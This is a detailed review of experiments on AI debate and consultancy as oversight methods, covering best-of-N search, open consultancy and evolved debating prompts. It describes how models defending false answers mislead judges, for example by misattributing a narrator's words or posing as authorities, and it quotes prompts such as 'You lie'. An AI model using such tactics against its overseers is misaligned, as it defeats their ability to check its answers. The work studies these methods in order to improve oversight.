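GPT-4-Turbo's gains levelled off by N = 16. The researchers suggest that the higher temperature at N = 32 may have made the drafts too varied. But the debater with 16 drafts won only 50.4% of its debates against the one with eight, and both used the same temperature, so the plateau seems to have started before the temperature changed. The model may have run out of arguments that the preference model could tell apart from its best ones. No debater used more than 32 drafts, so the tournament could not have shown a later decline like the one described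 in the last section.

Critique-and-refinement did worse than best-of-N for the same number of calls. Sixteen critiques gave GPT-4-Turbo no measurable gain over a single draft. Best-of-8 beat best-of-4 combined with eight critiques, even though the combination uses twice as many calls. Khan and colleagues infer that writing a useful critique is harder than recognising a good argument, at least for these models. They also showed Claude 2.1 examples of earlier debates. Eight examples raised its rating slightly and thirty-two lowered it, but best-of-8 easily beat both.

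### Other judges and another preference model

In the main tournament, GPT-4-Turbo both selected the arguments and judged them, so accuracy might have risen only because the search found arguments that suited this particular model. To check, Khan and colleagues gave the same transcripts to Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had not helped select the arguments. Accuracy rose with the debaters' rating under all three judges. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate at every level of debater skill, and its verdicts separated good debaters from bad ones most sharply.

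The gain from best-of-N carried over to judges that hadn't done the selecting, though some of the persuasiveness didn't. Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 came fourth under the GPT-4-Turbo judge, seventh under Claude 2.1 and eighth under GPT-3.5-Turbo. The advantage of best-of-N over critiques also shrank, and it disappeared under GPT-3.5-Turbo, which preferred Claude 2.1 with sixteen critiques to Claude 2.1 with four drafts. Some of this is because a noisy judge pulls every win rate towards 50%. That can't reverse a preference, but the reversals are only about as large as the sampling error. Best-of-N uses GPT-4-Turbo's verdict to pick the winning draft, while the critique method without extra drafts uses GPT-4-Turbo only to choose a critique, so it is less closely fitted to that model's preferences.

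The reverse test kept the GPT-4-Turbo judge and changed the preference model to GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions. Self-play accuracy fell, and its relation to debater skill became less clear. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the two models' different preferences and recommend using the same model as judge and preference model.

GPT-4-Base may also just have been a poor scorer. It was so biased towards answer A that it always predicted A when the researchers tried to use it to measure a judge's confidence. With a scorer that ranks arguments badly, best-of-16 behaves like a search with fewer drafts. The researchers also reused the ratings from the GPT-4-Turbo tournament, which may not fit debaters whose arguments were selected by GPT-4-Base. The experiment can't separate the effect of mismatched preferences from that of bad scoring. This matters because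 human judges never match a model's preferences exactly, and Khan and colleagues used a GPT-4-Turbo preference model in their main human trial as well.

Improving the judge also raised accuracy, separately from search. In debate, a majority vote over three runs of the GPT-4-Turbo judge raised accuracy by four percentage points, and showing the judge a few example debates with the correct answers raised it by about six. The vote seems to have cancelled some of the judge's random errors in debate, but it lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point when the judge heard only one side. In Iyengar's maths experiments, which polled several models instead of repeating runs of one, polling often reinforced the models' shared mistakes.

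### A lone consultant with the same search

The control condition is consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side. A single model has to argue for one answer, and a GPT-4-Turbo judge asks it questions over three rounds. The consultant gets 300 words per turn and each debater gets 150, so the judge reads the same amount in both conditions. Each question runs twice, once with a consultant arguing for the correct answer and once for the wrong one, so a judge that always accepts the consultant's answer is right half the time.

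With GPT-4-Turbo consultants at N = 16, the judge was right 54% of the time, compared with 76% for debate. Judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, and consultants arguing for the wrong answer gained the most from search. Khan and colleagues found that both best-of-N and critique-and-refinement were associated with more accurate verdicts in debate but less accurate ones in consultancy, where no opponent argues back.

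Simple arithmetic forces some of the decline. Judge accuracy depends on T − F, the gap between the win rates with true and false answers, and since T can't exceed 100%, a consultant with an overall win rate w above 50% leaves the judge with an accuracy of at most

1.5 − w

If a consultant convinces the judge 80% of the time, the judge can be at most 70% accurate, and if the consultant always wins, accuracy is 50%. This ceiling doesn't apply to self-play debate, where one copy always loses and the win rate stays at 50%. The researchers added a point at 50% accuracy and a 100% win rate to their measured results before fitting the downward trend line. That point is true by definition, but no consultant in the experiment reached it, and the slope of the line partly depends on it.

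The ceiling doesn't explain why the false consultants improved more than the true ones. Khan and colleagues suggest the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard training that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. A model trained this way already argues well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones. Search would then help the wrong side more, partly by letting it explore deceptive approaches.

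Training can't fully explain their debate results. The debaters were the same models with the same training, so if search mainly improves weak arguments for false answers, the correct side's advantage should have shrunk in debate as well. Instead it grew, so the presence of an opponent must change how much search helps each side.

One plausible reason is that debaters had more room to improve than consultants. An unopposed consultant with the correct answer already convinces the judge most of the time, so better drafts can add little. A debater with the correct answer faces an opponent who quotes the story against it, and even at N = 16 it lost about a quarter of its debates, so better evidence could still help. The correct side also searches, which limits how much better arguments help the false side.

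It is also unclear how much the search increased deception. Khan and colleagues found that the scores of the sixteen drafts in debates varied more for the incorrect debater. They think it writes many poor arguments, which best-of-N discards. Some of the poor drafts may have been partial concessions. In consultancy, minor edits to the critique prompts sometimes produced concessions on another 2–3% of questions. When the researchers gave the incorrect debater tips on deception, judge accuracy went up, usually because the model admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. A consultant can therefore become more persuasive just by no longer admitting that its answer is wrong, without getting better at deceiving.

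The 54% also depends on how many rounds of questions the judge gets. When the researchers allowed up to six rounds, accuracy in consultancy improved because consultants, including those arguing for the incorrect answer, became less persuasive as the rounds went on. The researchers suspect that the model judge defers less as it asks more questions.

### Whether random assignment is a fair baseline

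Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, objected to the baseline roughly because nobody would hire an adviser and let a coin toss decide the advice. Roger instead proposed open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend and training rewards it for how strongly the judge believes that answer. If true answers are easier to argue for, the reward pushes the model towards the truth, even if it would otherwise mislead the judge. To answer a new question, one takes the answer the model chooses.

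A toy example in *Open consultancy* shows how open consultancy could beat debate. Suppose the judge reads only Spanish and a tiny share of the story's quotations are in Spanish. The judge can then seldom understand the evidence, so the outcome of a debate is close to a coin toss. A consultant who doesn't know which quotations the judge can read does best by always defending the truth, in case the judge can read the relevant ones. The consultant's choice of side is then better evidence of the right answer than the judge's verdict. Roger estimated a 0.7 probability that a trained open consultant would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY, but he ran no experiment.

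Roger also read the tournament's consultancy results differently. As N rises, the gap between true and false consultants narrows in win rates, but he expected it to widen in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Both can happen at once. If, to use invented numbers, search raised the true consultant's win rate from 90% to 96% and the false one's from 60% to 75%, judge accuracy would fall from 65% to about 60%. But the true consultant's odds of winning would rise from 9 to 24 and the false one's from 1.5 to 3, so the true consultant's odds would go from 6 times the false one's to 8 times. Roger considers log odds the natural scale for rewarding a model, and on that scale search would have made the truth more attractive to a consultant free to choose which answer to defend.

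In the replies to *Open consultancy*, a researcher who had run such experiments defended assigning answers by coin toss, saying it was meant as a research tool, never as a way to use AI advice. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can reach 90% accuracy by deferring to it, without supervising anything. Starting from even odds shows how much information the judge gains from each method and puts debate and consultancy on the same footing. The researcher thought open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the model also chooses its answer. Roger accepted random assignment as a baseline for debugging debate, but still thought that anyone asking how best to use untrusted experts should compare debate with the strongest alternative.

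Khan, who led the tournament study, disputed the assumption that true answers are easier to defend when there is no opponent. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either one alone. A judge who saw both would choose only one, so the decision depends largely on comparing them. Roger agreed that interaction between arguments often matters and that debate will probably do better for very capable systems. He said it is an empirical question when this starts to matter.

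The dispute depends on whether a convincing lone argument is usually as easy to write for a false answer as for the true one. The tournament gives some evidence for Roger's side, since consultants arguing for the true answer won more often than those arguing for a false one, even under heavy search. But it used stories with verifiable quotations, where lying is fairly hard, and Khan was worried about questions on which the judge can't check anything. The dispute affects how impressive debate's 76% accuracy looks beside consultancy's 54%, but not the finding that accuracy rose with debaters' persuasiveness, because that comparison involved no consultants.

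Kenton and colleagues later tested both versions. Debate beat randomly assigned consultancy on all their tasks. When the models could choose their own answer, the judge accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) rejects evaluating these methods by comparing their judge accuracy with consultancy's. It proposes the agent score difference, which is the score a model earns when arguing for the true answer minus the score it earns when arguing for the false one. If a win scores 1 and a loss 0, this difference is T − F and ranks methods exactly as judge accuracy does. If the score is the log odds that the judge assigns, the two measures can rank methods differently, as in the invented example with the two consultants.

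## Tests on other tasks and with other kinds of search

The 2024 tournament drew all its questions from one collection of science-fiction stories. Its main result was that judge accuracy rises with the debaters' Elo rating. Valentine, one of the researchers, noted that the team had tested this only on those stories and hoped someone would look for the same trend on other datasets. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for it on nine tasks. They found a weaker trend, and their version of best-of-N didn't make judges noticeably more accurate.

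### Nine tasks, three with a hidden text

In three of the tasks, the debaters can read a text that the judge can't. Kenton and colleagues call these tasks extractive because the debaters extract passages from the text. The QuALITY task uses the questions Khan and colleagues had selected. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. GPQA has very hard science questions, and the hidden text is an expert's explanation of the correct answer.

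One BoolQ question asks whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. According to the hidden article, the cystic duct joins another duct to form the common bile duct. The debater with the false answer quoted this and argued that the cystic duct is therefore part of the common bile duct, and so the same thing. Its opponent easily found a refutation, quoting the same sentence to show that they are two structures.

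Five more tasks, which the researchers call closed, have no hidden text. They cover exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), school maths problems whose answers are short programs (GSM8KQA), logic puzzles (PrOntoQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and GPQA without the expert's explanation. The ninth task, MMMU, has college-level questions about images, which the judge also sees. On these six tasks, debaters can help the judge only by reasoning better or knowing more.

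In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each task had 128 questions with two answers each. Where a dataset offered several wrong answers, the researchers generally picked one at random, whereas Khan and colleagues had used the most tempting one. A random wrong answer is often easier to spot, which probably limited how much debate could help.

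### Picking the most persuasive of four drafts

In each round of a debate, each debater wrote four drafts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given much the same instructions as the judge, then read the four side by side and picked the most persuasive.

In the tournament, the preference model scored each draft separately against a stock opponent line. Kenton and colleagues instead compared drafts with each other, because they couldn't get the probabilities needed for this scoring from their debater model and because they thought comparing real drafts was more principled than comparing each one with a dummy. They used the debater model, instead of the judge, to select drafts because they expected it to be best at judging arguments. As a result, a much stronger model chose the arguments when Gemma 7B was the judge, while Gemini 1.5 Pro both selected and judged the arguments when it was the judge, though it answered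 a different question in each role.

Cutting the drafts from four to one didn't substantially reduce judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for training debaters, since best-of-N is meant to stand in for training. In the July 2024 version of the paper, they add that four drafts seemed to raise the debater's Elo rating without significantly raising accuracy. The NeurIPS version omits that sentence.

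Four drafts is not much search, since a refutation that appears in one draft in ten will usually be missing from all four. But in the tournament, Claude 2.1 with four drafts beat Claude 2.1 with one, so some effect on persuasiveness was to be expected.

Accuracy is harder to measure precisely. At 75% accuracy, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way on the 640 closed questions, and seven or eight on the 128 questions of a single task. The margin can be even larger for the difference between two conditions. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large gain from four drafts, but it could easily have missed a gain of two or three points.

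Kenton and colleagues also didn't test search where it might help rebuttal most, which is when a debater can sample several replies to an argument the opponent has just made. In their main debates, as in the tournament, both debaters wrote at the same time. They tried letting one debater go second and see the opponent's latest argument first, which made no significant difference, but in those debates each debater wrote only one draft per turn.

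### Stronger debaters and judge accuracy

To measure persuasiveness, Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro with one draft, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with four drafts. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 pairings. Their Elo formula divides rating differences by 500 instead of the usual 400, so a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 61% instead of 64%, and their ratings are hard to compare directly with the tournament's.

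These debates consisted only of opening arguments. A debater knew the opposing answer and could attack it, but couldn't reply to the argument for it. The ratings therefore leave out much of what debate is supposed to add.

Every debater earned a higher rating with correct answers than with incorrect ones. On extractive tasks, debaters with higher overall ratings had a slightly larger advantage, and judge accuracy was also higher. On closed tasks, the advantage showed no clear trend, and ratings and judge accuracy varied less between debaters. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the tournament's finding may not generalise well beyond QuALITY.

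Only one pair among the five debaters differs in search alone, so the trend mostly comes from comparing weak models with strong ones. The ratings may also be biased, as Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities would suggest. The researchers speculate that models prefer writing from their own family, which would raise the win rate of debaters from the judge's family without helping the judge find the right answer.

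### Debate, consultancy and the judge alone

The judge's accuracy without help is a more demanding baseline than consultancy. The table compares debate with this baseline, where the judge answers without seeing the hidden text if the task has one.

| Judge | Extractive tasks | Closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | debate no better | debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | debate better | debate better (p = 0.037) |
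| Gemini 1.0 Pro | debate better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | debate better | debate worse |

The GPT-3.5 result on closed tasks is the only one that clearly favours debate when the judge could see everything, and p = 0.037 is weak evidence when four judges were tested. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the image task, where debate and answering alone didn't differ significantly. A debate gives the judge only part of what is in the text, and on extractive tasks every judge, even Gemma 7B, did best when it read the text itself.

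Debate beat consultancy when consultants were randomly assigned the answer to defend. The result on the image task is doubtful, because Kenton and colleagues call the difference significant in the main text and not significant in an appendix. They describe drawing four drafts for debaters but not for consultants, so search may account for a little of debate's lead. Search had little effect on accuracy, so the difference in drafts probably matters less than the random assignment, which they say makes consultancy a weak baseline.

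### Letting the model choose its answer

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, which Roger had proposed, and introduced open debate. In open debate, one debater (the protagonist) defends the answer it prefers and the other must defend the other answer.

This analysis reused existing conversations. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered each question directly, with the text if there was one, and the analysis included only the consultancies that defended its answer. In debates, the debater defending that answer was labelled the protagonist. The model chose correctly on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of image questions.

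In open consultancy, the judge found the consultant about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Compared with open consultancy, the judge in open debate did somewhat worse when the protagonist was right but much better when the protagonist was wrong.

Overall accuracy tends to hide this, because the model is usually right. If the judge is correct in a share *a* of the cases where the model chose correctly and a share *b* of those where it chose wrongly, its accuracy on closed tasks is

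0.84*a* + 0.16*b*

To give higher overall accuracy than consultancy, debate then has to gain more than five points when the model chose wrong for every point it loses when the model chose right. On extractive tasks, where the model is right more often, it has to gain more than seven. Open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than open debate on extractive tasks, and on the other tasks the strongest judge did about equally well with either.

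The model's mistakes matter more for training than their share of the questions suggests. A judge that nearly always agrees with the model also rewards its errors. Kenton and colleagues see this risk in open consultancy.

The experiment doesn't settle Roger's prediction that trained open consultants would do better than debate, because the model picked the answer it thought correct and had not learned through training which answers it could argue most convincingly. The debaters also had to defend different answers, and Kenton and colleagues suggest letting them defend the same answer in future work.

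### Why the gains were smaller when the judge could read everything

The most obvious explanation is that the debaters had no hidden quotations to reveal. On QuALITY, a debater can give the judge a fact it has no other way of learning, whereas on a maths problem the judge already has all the information and the debater can only point out something the judge overlooked. The flat Elo trend on closed tasks fits this, as does the tournament's finding that judges were more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and prose. But this can't fully explain the weak effect of search, because four drafts gave no consistent gain on extractive tasks either.

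The selector might explain why search didn't consistently improve accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the selector was a different model from the judge. Asking the selector which draft is most persuasive may also favour style more than asking which answer is right, though nobody has compared the two prompts. But search didn't consistently help even when Gemini 1.5 Pro was both selector and judge. If choosing from four drafts did raise Elo, as the July version suggests, the selector was picking arguments that won more debates but didn't favour the truth.

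Weak judging has the most direct evidence, at least on closed tasks. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, 12 each from PrOntoQA and TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the false argument. In the other, the honest side debated poorly. On TruthfulQA, six of the questions were ambiguous and the false side exploited a reading that favored its answer, while only two errors came from obviously weak debating by the honest side.

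So a better honest argument would clearly have addressed three of the 24 errors. Finding refutations doesn't help much if the judge ignores them, and an ambiguous question may have no refutation. The sample is small and covers two tasks, but the result contrasts with that of Khan and colleagues, who found missing quotations in debates with human judges.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges were not used to judging debates, because standard training mostly teaches models to answer questions directly. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* describes a follow-up in which GPT-3.5 did better as a judge after fine-tuning on debates between copies of GPT-4o than after fine-tuning to answer the same questions without a debate. A GPT-4o judge showed no such difference. So debate can help a weaker judge even when no text is hidden from it, if the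 judge has learned to use debates.

Even there, best-of-4 didn't seem to raise the debaters' Elo rating. When a reader found this odd, George, who worked on the study, replied that the difference wasn't statistically significant. Training the judge seems to have recovered some of the benefit of debate, but there is still no good evidence that search adds to that benefit on closed tasks.

### Evolving strategies instead of sampling arguments

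Best-of-N searches over arguments about one question, whereas *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) searches over general instructions for how to debate. Its method, DebateQD, is a quality-diversity search, which improves a population of candidates while keeping several distinct types. An ordinary search might converge on whichever style wins most often.

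The population starts with 35 short prompts, five in each of seven categories: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception and inept persuasion. The prompts range from "You use logical deduction to win debates" to "You lie" and "You're god". Each generation then goes as follows:

1. The prompts compete in a Swiss tournament on QuALITY questions, with the story hidden from the judge.
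2. The software fits an Elo rating to each prompt.
3. Within each category, the lower-rated half drops out. In the inept category the higher-rated half drops out instead, which keeps some deliberately bad debaters around as a control.
4. A language model reads the survivors and writes new prompts in the same category to replace the ones that were lost.

After 20 generations, the researchers tested the 15 highest-rated entries on new questions. They repeated this with Qwen 2.5, an open model, at 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The debaters, judge and prompt writer all came from the same model family, so the hidden story was the debaters' main advantage.

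Reedi and colleagues ran the search with two objectives. Under the persuasion objective, a prompt's rating depends on how often it beats other prompts, which requires no answer key. Under the truth objective, two prompts form a team that argues opposite sides, and the team scores when the judge picks the correct answer. If R_T is the team's rating and R_q is the difficulty of the question, the expected chance of a correct verdict is

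1 / (1 + 10^((R_q − R_T)/400))

The persuasion objective selects for win rate and the truth objective for judge accuracy. The instructions to the prompt writer also differ, although Reedi and colleagues describe the objective as the only thing that changes. Under the persuasion objective, the writer has to produce a prompt that is as persuasive as possible, and under the truth objective, a pair of prompts that seeks the truth.

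The main result is the gap between accuracy on the training questions, which were used in the search, and accuracy on new ones. A positive gap suggests that the strategies overfit the training questions. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, first for the persuasion objective and then for the truth objective.

| Questions in each set | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 / 11.7 | 1.5 / 3.3 | −7.1 / 2.6 |
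| 5 | −2.8 / 4.7 | −1.9 / 0.0 | −2.3 / −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 2.5 | −0.7 / 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 / 0.2 | −0.3 / −1.9 | −0.4 / 2.8 |

The persuasion objective gives the smaller gap in ten of the twelve comparisons. The largest difference, 13.9 points, comes from the smallest model with three questions. A truth objective provides very little signal with so few questions, so overfitting is unsurprising. At 100 questions, the differences range from about half a point to three points, and one of the three comparisons favours the truth objective.

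A small gap also doesn't imply high accuracy, since a strategy that gets 60% on both sets has no gap. Reedi and colleagues report that the truth objective often gave higher accuracy on the training questions, but that persuasion frequently matched or beat it on the new ones. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the 15 selected entries, so they don't reflect how much the results might change with a different three or ten questions.

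Judge accuracy on new questions rose with a prompt's Elo rating (correlation 0.89 for the 7B model and ten questions). This agrees with the tournament's main result, but the plot covers all seven categories, including the inept prompts that the search was designed to keep bad. Those prompts extend the low end of the range and probably strengthen the correlation.

The rise in ratings over the generations also needs careful interpretation. In a printed example from the deception category, the seed prompt "You try to manipulate" went from 485 points at the start to 628 by generation 15. The prompt itself hadn't changed, so at least part of its rise came from changes in its opponents, such as the inept prompts getting worse.

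The researchers compared the evolved prompts with a baseline in which a model wrote the same number of prompts from examples, without selection between rounds. Excluding the inept category, the evolved prompts averaged 544 Elo points and the baseline prompts 412. The researchers describe this as beating a best-of-N style method, but the baseline samples strategies rather than individual arguments, and they did not compare the evolved prompts with drawing sixteen arguments and keeping the best.

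### What evolved strategies can tell us about refutations

In principle, a better strategy could find refutations that best-of-N can't. Best-of-N draws more drafts without changing p, the chance that any one draft contains a refutation, whereas a different prompt can change p. A debater that overlooks the trotting mule every time it reads the story might notice it if the prompt told it to check the opponent's answer against each scene.

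However, DebateQD doesn't select for this. It keeps the prompts that win verdicts, and a claim of expertise counts as much as a contradicting quotation if the judge believes it. The evolved deception prompts told the debater to present itself as the leading authority on the topic and to stress a broad consensus, though neither has much to do with what happens in a short story. In the 7B run with 100 questions, rationality prompts led for most of the search, but deception prompts overtook them in the last two generations.

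The method preserves diversity of style. The researchers measured diversity as the distance between prompts in an embedding, a numerical representation of their meaning, and the evolved prompts scored 0.37, compared with 0.30 for the baseline. But an emotional debater and a logical one can quote the same line from the story and miss the same refutation. The prompts also became longer and more complex, growing in one category from about 10 words to over 200. Reedi and colleagues think longer prompts may give better instructions, but they also raise the possibility that the judge's preference for length played a part.

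Reedi and colleagues left a closer reading of the debates to future work, so their results don't show whether honest debaters quoted contradicting lines more often after 20 generations than at the start. They warn that persuasion shouldn't be the only objective, since it can reward deception.

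## What the selected arguments contained

Finding out whether search surfaced refutations requires examining the arguments it selected, because ratings and accuracy alone can't show this. Khan and colleagues did some of this for their own debates by counting quotations, running debates without quotations or without prose, and reading every debate and consultancy that human judges got wrong in their final trial.

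### More and longer quotations

The counts come from the self-play debates on 400 questions. The software treats a quotation as verified if the debater marked it as a quotation and the words match the story, apart from punctuation and capitalization. All other quotations count as unverified, including accurate ones that the debater did not mark.

For every base model, debaters that used best-of-N or critique-and-refinement gave more verified quotations on average. Stronger debaters tended to use longer verified quotations, while weaker ones more often repeated quotations or made them up. The researchers counted a quotation as made up if it was over seven words long and shared no phrasing with the story. GPT-4-Turbo's quotations were mostly verified, which the researchers think is one reason it was more persuasive than Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The Claude models quoted more often but used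 shorter passages.

Search improved the evidence that reached the judge, but it could have done this without finding anything new in the story. The preference model's input marks which quotations are verified, and its prompt instructs it not to trust the rest. If a weak debater misquotes the story in half of its drafts, sixteen drafts will almost always include several accurate drafts, and search can select one of them.

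The counts also don't distinguish quotations that support an argument from quotations that refute one. In the invented story about Hobbs, the line about the doctor's table and the line about the trotting mule would each count as one verified quotation. Khan and colleagues report the counts by model, not by side, so the increase could come from the honest debater, the dishonest one or both.

The judge's preference for verified quotations depended on its prompt. With the researchers' first prompts, the judge believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. They tested this on 150 questions by relabelling one side's verified quotations as unverified, or removing the marks. With the early prompt, these changes hardly affected judge accuracy. With a stricter prompt, accuracy was high when the false side lost its verified labels and low when the honest side lost them. Search against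 a judge with the early prompt could have favoured convincing invented quotations. The stricter prompt discourages this, but it also makes the judge rely so heavily on the label that a real quotation without one does little to help the honest side.

### Length and position

Search could also have exploited the judge's preference for long arguments. Khan and colleagues ran a six-player tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, and Elo ratings rose with the word count. In early experiments, critique-and-refinement often produced much longer arguments and a higher win rate, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved.

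Argument length was controlled with a target of 100 words and a limit of 70 to 150. If too few drafts met the limit, the software added rejected ones and trimmed any that were too long. The limit left some room for padding, since a 150-word draft is about twice as long as a 70-word one, but GPT-4-Turbo usually stayed close to 100 words, so search had little variation in length to exploit. Critique-and-refinement produced longer arguments than the other methods, yet best-of-N won more debates, so length probably doesn't explain best-of-N's lead.

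GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest bias towards an answer's position, while GPT-4-Turbo's was similar to that of human judges. In 25% of the cases the researchers counted, swapping the answers reversed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict but left it more than 98% confident.

This bias is harder for best-of-N to exploit than length is, because all of a debater's drafts in a round defend the same position. A judge that leans towards A raises or lowers all sixteen scores together and mostly leaves their order unchanged, so the bias mainly affects the final verdict.

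*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports that the second debater has a significant advantage when debaters take turns. The tournament avoided this by having both sides write at the same time.

### Quotations without prose, and prose without quotations

Khan and colleagues tried three versions of the debate. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with prose alone. In consultancy, the judge was also less accurate with prose alone than with quotations.

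A debater that can only quote has to defend a false answer with real lines from the story that seem to support it. If it can also add prose, it can make claims about who said those lines, when they said them and what they meant, which a judge without the story can't check. A debater that uses no quotations can make up a version of the story in which its answer is true. If the honest debater objects, the judge has to choose between two claims it can't verify.

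The questions also favour the honest side when the evidence is visible, because the untimed readers all agreed on the correct answer and found the question unambiguous. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone, even though the debater arguing for the wrong answer had sixteen drafts in which to find misleading lines.

The comparison doesn't show how much search contributed, because Khan and colleagues used N = 16 in all three versions. With prose alone, search could only choose between different wordings and invented claims, so the wording account predicts the low accuracy. But accuracy might have been just as low with a single draft, since the judge had no evidence.

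The researchers kept both quotations and prose in their main experiments because people find that format more natural to read. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey during the human trials, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. How much the debaters' words help also depends on the task. In later experiments on coding and reasoning problems, Elasky and Nakasako found that removing the debaters' speeches did not make judges less accurate.

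### What selection discarded

The gap between the preference model's highest and lowest scores among the sixteen drafts was wider for the false debater than for the true one. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that best-of-N discards poor arguments.

The percentage scale may exaggerate the difference in spread. Suppose the honest debater's drafts score between 90% and 99%, and the false debater's between 40% and 90%. The second range is more than five times as wide. But the best draft's odds of winning are 11 times the worst draft's for the honest debater and 13.5 times for the false debater, so the spreads are similar when measured in odds.

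A wide range also doesn't mean that search helped much. The gain from best-of-N is the difference between the best draft and a typical one, while the range is the difference between the best and the worst. If fifteen drafts are equally good and one concedes the debate, the range is wide, but a single random draft would have been as good as the best one fifteen times out of sixteen.

Khan and colleagues list four common faults in their debaters' arguments: repeating quotations, using unverified ones, accidentally helping the opponent, and overlooking lines that would strengthen the case. A preference model can detect the first three from the draft and the transcript. Without the story, it can't detect the fourth, and can only favour a draft that happens to include a useful line.

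In the printed pair of drafts about the con man, the lower-scoring draft quotes the narrator saying that he "could appreciate his cleverness intellectually". The other draft quotes only suspicion and dismissal. The first draft may have scored lower because its quotation gives the opponent something to use. If so, search avoided a mistake but found no new evidence.

Choosing among existing drafts can still find refutations that a single draft would usually miss. If one draft in sixteen contains a refutation on average, and the preference model always ranks such a draft first, best-of-16 raises the share of arguments with a refutation from 6% to 64%. Scores alone can't show whether this happened, because they also rise when search avoids drafts that contain a concession.

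### The verdicts that human judges got wrong

In the main human trial, 21 judges who hadn't read the stories gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The debaters and consultants were GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, and GPT-4-Turbo also chose which drafts to use. The judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, a total of 161 wrong verdicts. For each one, the researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, and recorded every cause they found.

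They report the causes as percentages, which fit 57 wrong verdicts in debates and 104 in consultancies. The table gives the main ones.

| Cause | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The side with the correct answer chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% |
| The correct debater didn't adequately answer its opponent | 26% | – |
| Quotations can't easily show that the answer is correct | 26% | 5% |
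| The judge misread the transcript or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| The correct answer needs large inferences beyond the text | 14% | 4% |
| The transcript was confusing | 9% | 1% |
| The side with the correct answer used unverified quotations | 0% | 3% |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a consultant with the wrong answer | – | 74% |

Poor quotations by the honest debater contributed to about 38 of the 57 wrong verdicts in debates, and failure to answer the opponent contributed to about 15. The honest debater often didn't use a line in the story that clearly showed the correct answer or disproved a claim by the false debater. It also often repeated an earlier quotation instead of giving new evidence.

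This is direct evidence that best-of-16 left refutations out of the debate. The debater had the whole story and sixteen drafts per round, but the decisive line still didn't reach the judge. Unverified quotations, which the preference model can detect, caused none of the losses in debates. The most common cause was one it can't detect without the story. GPT-4-Turbo seldom misquotes even without search, so search may not be the only reason that unverified quotations caused no losses.

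The 67% doesn't measure how often a refutation was missing, because some of the unused lines would only have supported the true answer, and repetition also counts as poor quotation. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts, the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence already in it, so better quotations would not have prevented every wrong verdict.

The researchers read only the debates that judges got wrong, so there is no comparison with the debates that judges got right. Honest debaters may have quoted the decisive line in most of those, or they may have missed it just as often and won on general support. A decisive line is also easier to spot when the reader already knows the answer and the opponent's argument.

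The consultancy errors show why an opponent is useful. One question asks why nobody in a town knows a man called Haron Gorka. He is an interstellar visitor, but the consultant had to argue that he was using a fake name. The judge asked whether he might be a visitor from space and still chose the fake name, with 55% confidence. The consultant had no reason to quote the story's line about Gorka's people visiting "every habitable star system", but an opponent would have had good reason to quote it.

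### A debate lost over who was speaking

In one of the printed debates, an honest debater misses a refutation. The question is what a character named Paul is doing in Tangier. The correct answer is that he is looking for a source of protein, and the false answer is that he is scouting locations for thrill-seeking tourists.

In the story, the narrator asks Paul what he is doing on Earth. Paul says he is researching for a meat trust and asks the narrator the same question. The narrator replies that he is scouting for thrill tourists, who come to watch the wars he stirs up. The passage ends with "Paul frowned. 'That sort of practice could spoil an awful lot of good meat.'"

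The honest debater opened by quoting the meat trust line. The false debater quoted the narrator's reply and claimed Paul had said it. The software verified both quotations because it checks only that the words are in the story, not who speaks them.

In the second round, the honest debater correctly said that its opponent had attributed the narrator's words to Paul, but it supported this only by repeating the meat trust line. The false debater then called the meat trust a side detail. In the last round, the honest debater repeated the quotation again. The false debater claimed that the narrator had asked the question and Paul had answered with the line about thrill tourists, and the debate ended before the honest debater could reply.

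The judge wrote that neither side had given verified evidence of who was speaking, such as the words "said Paul", and chose the false answer with 55% confidence.

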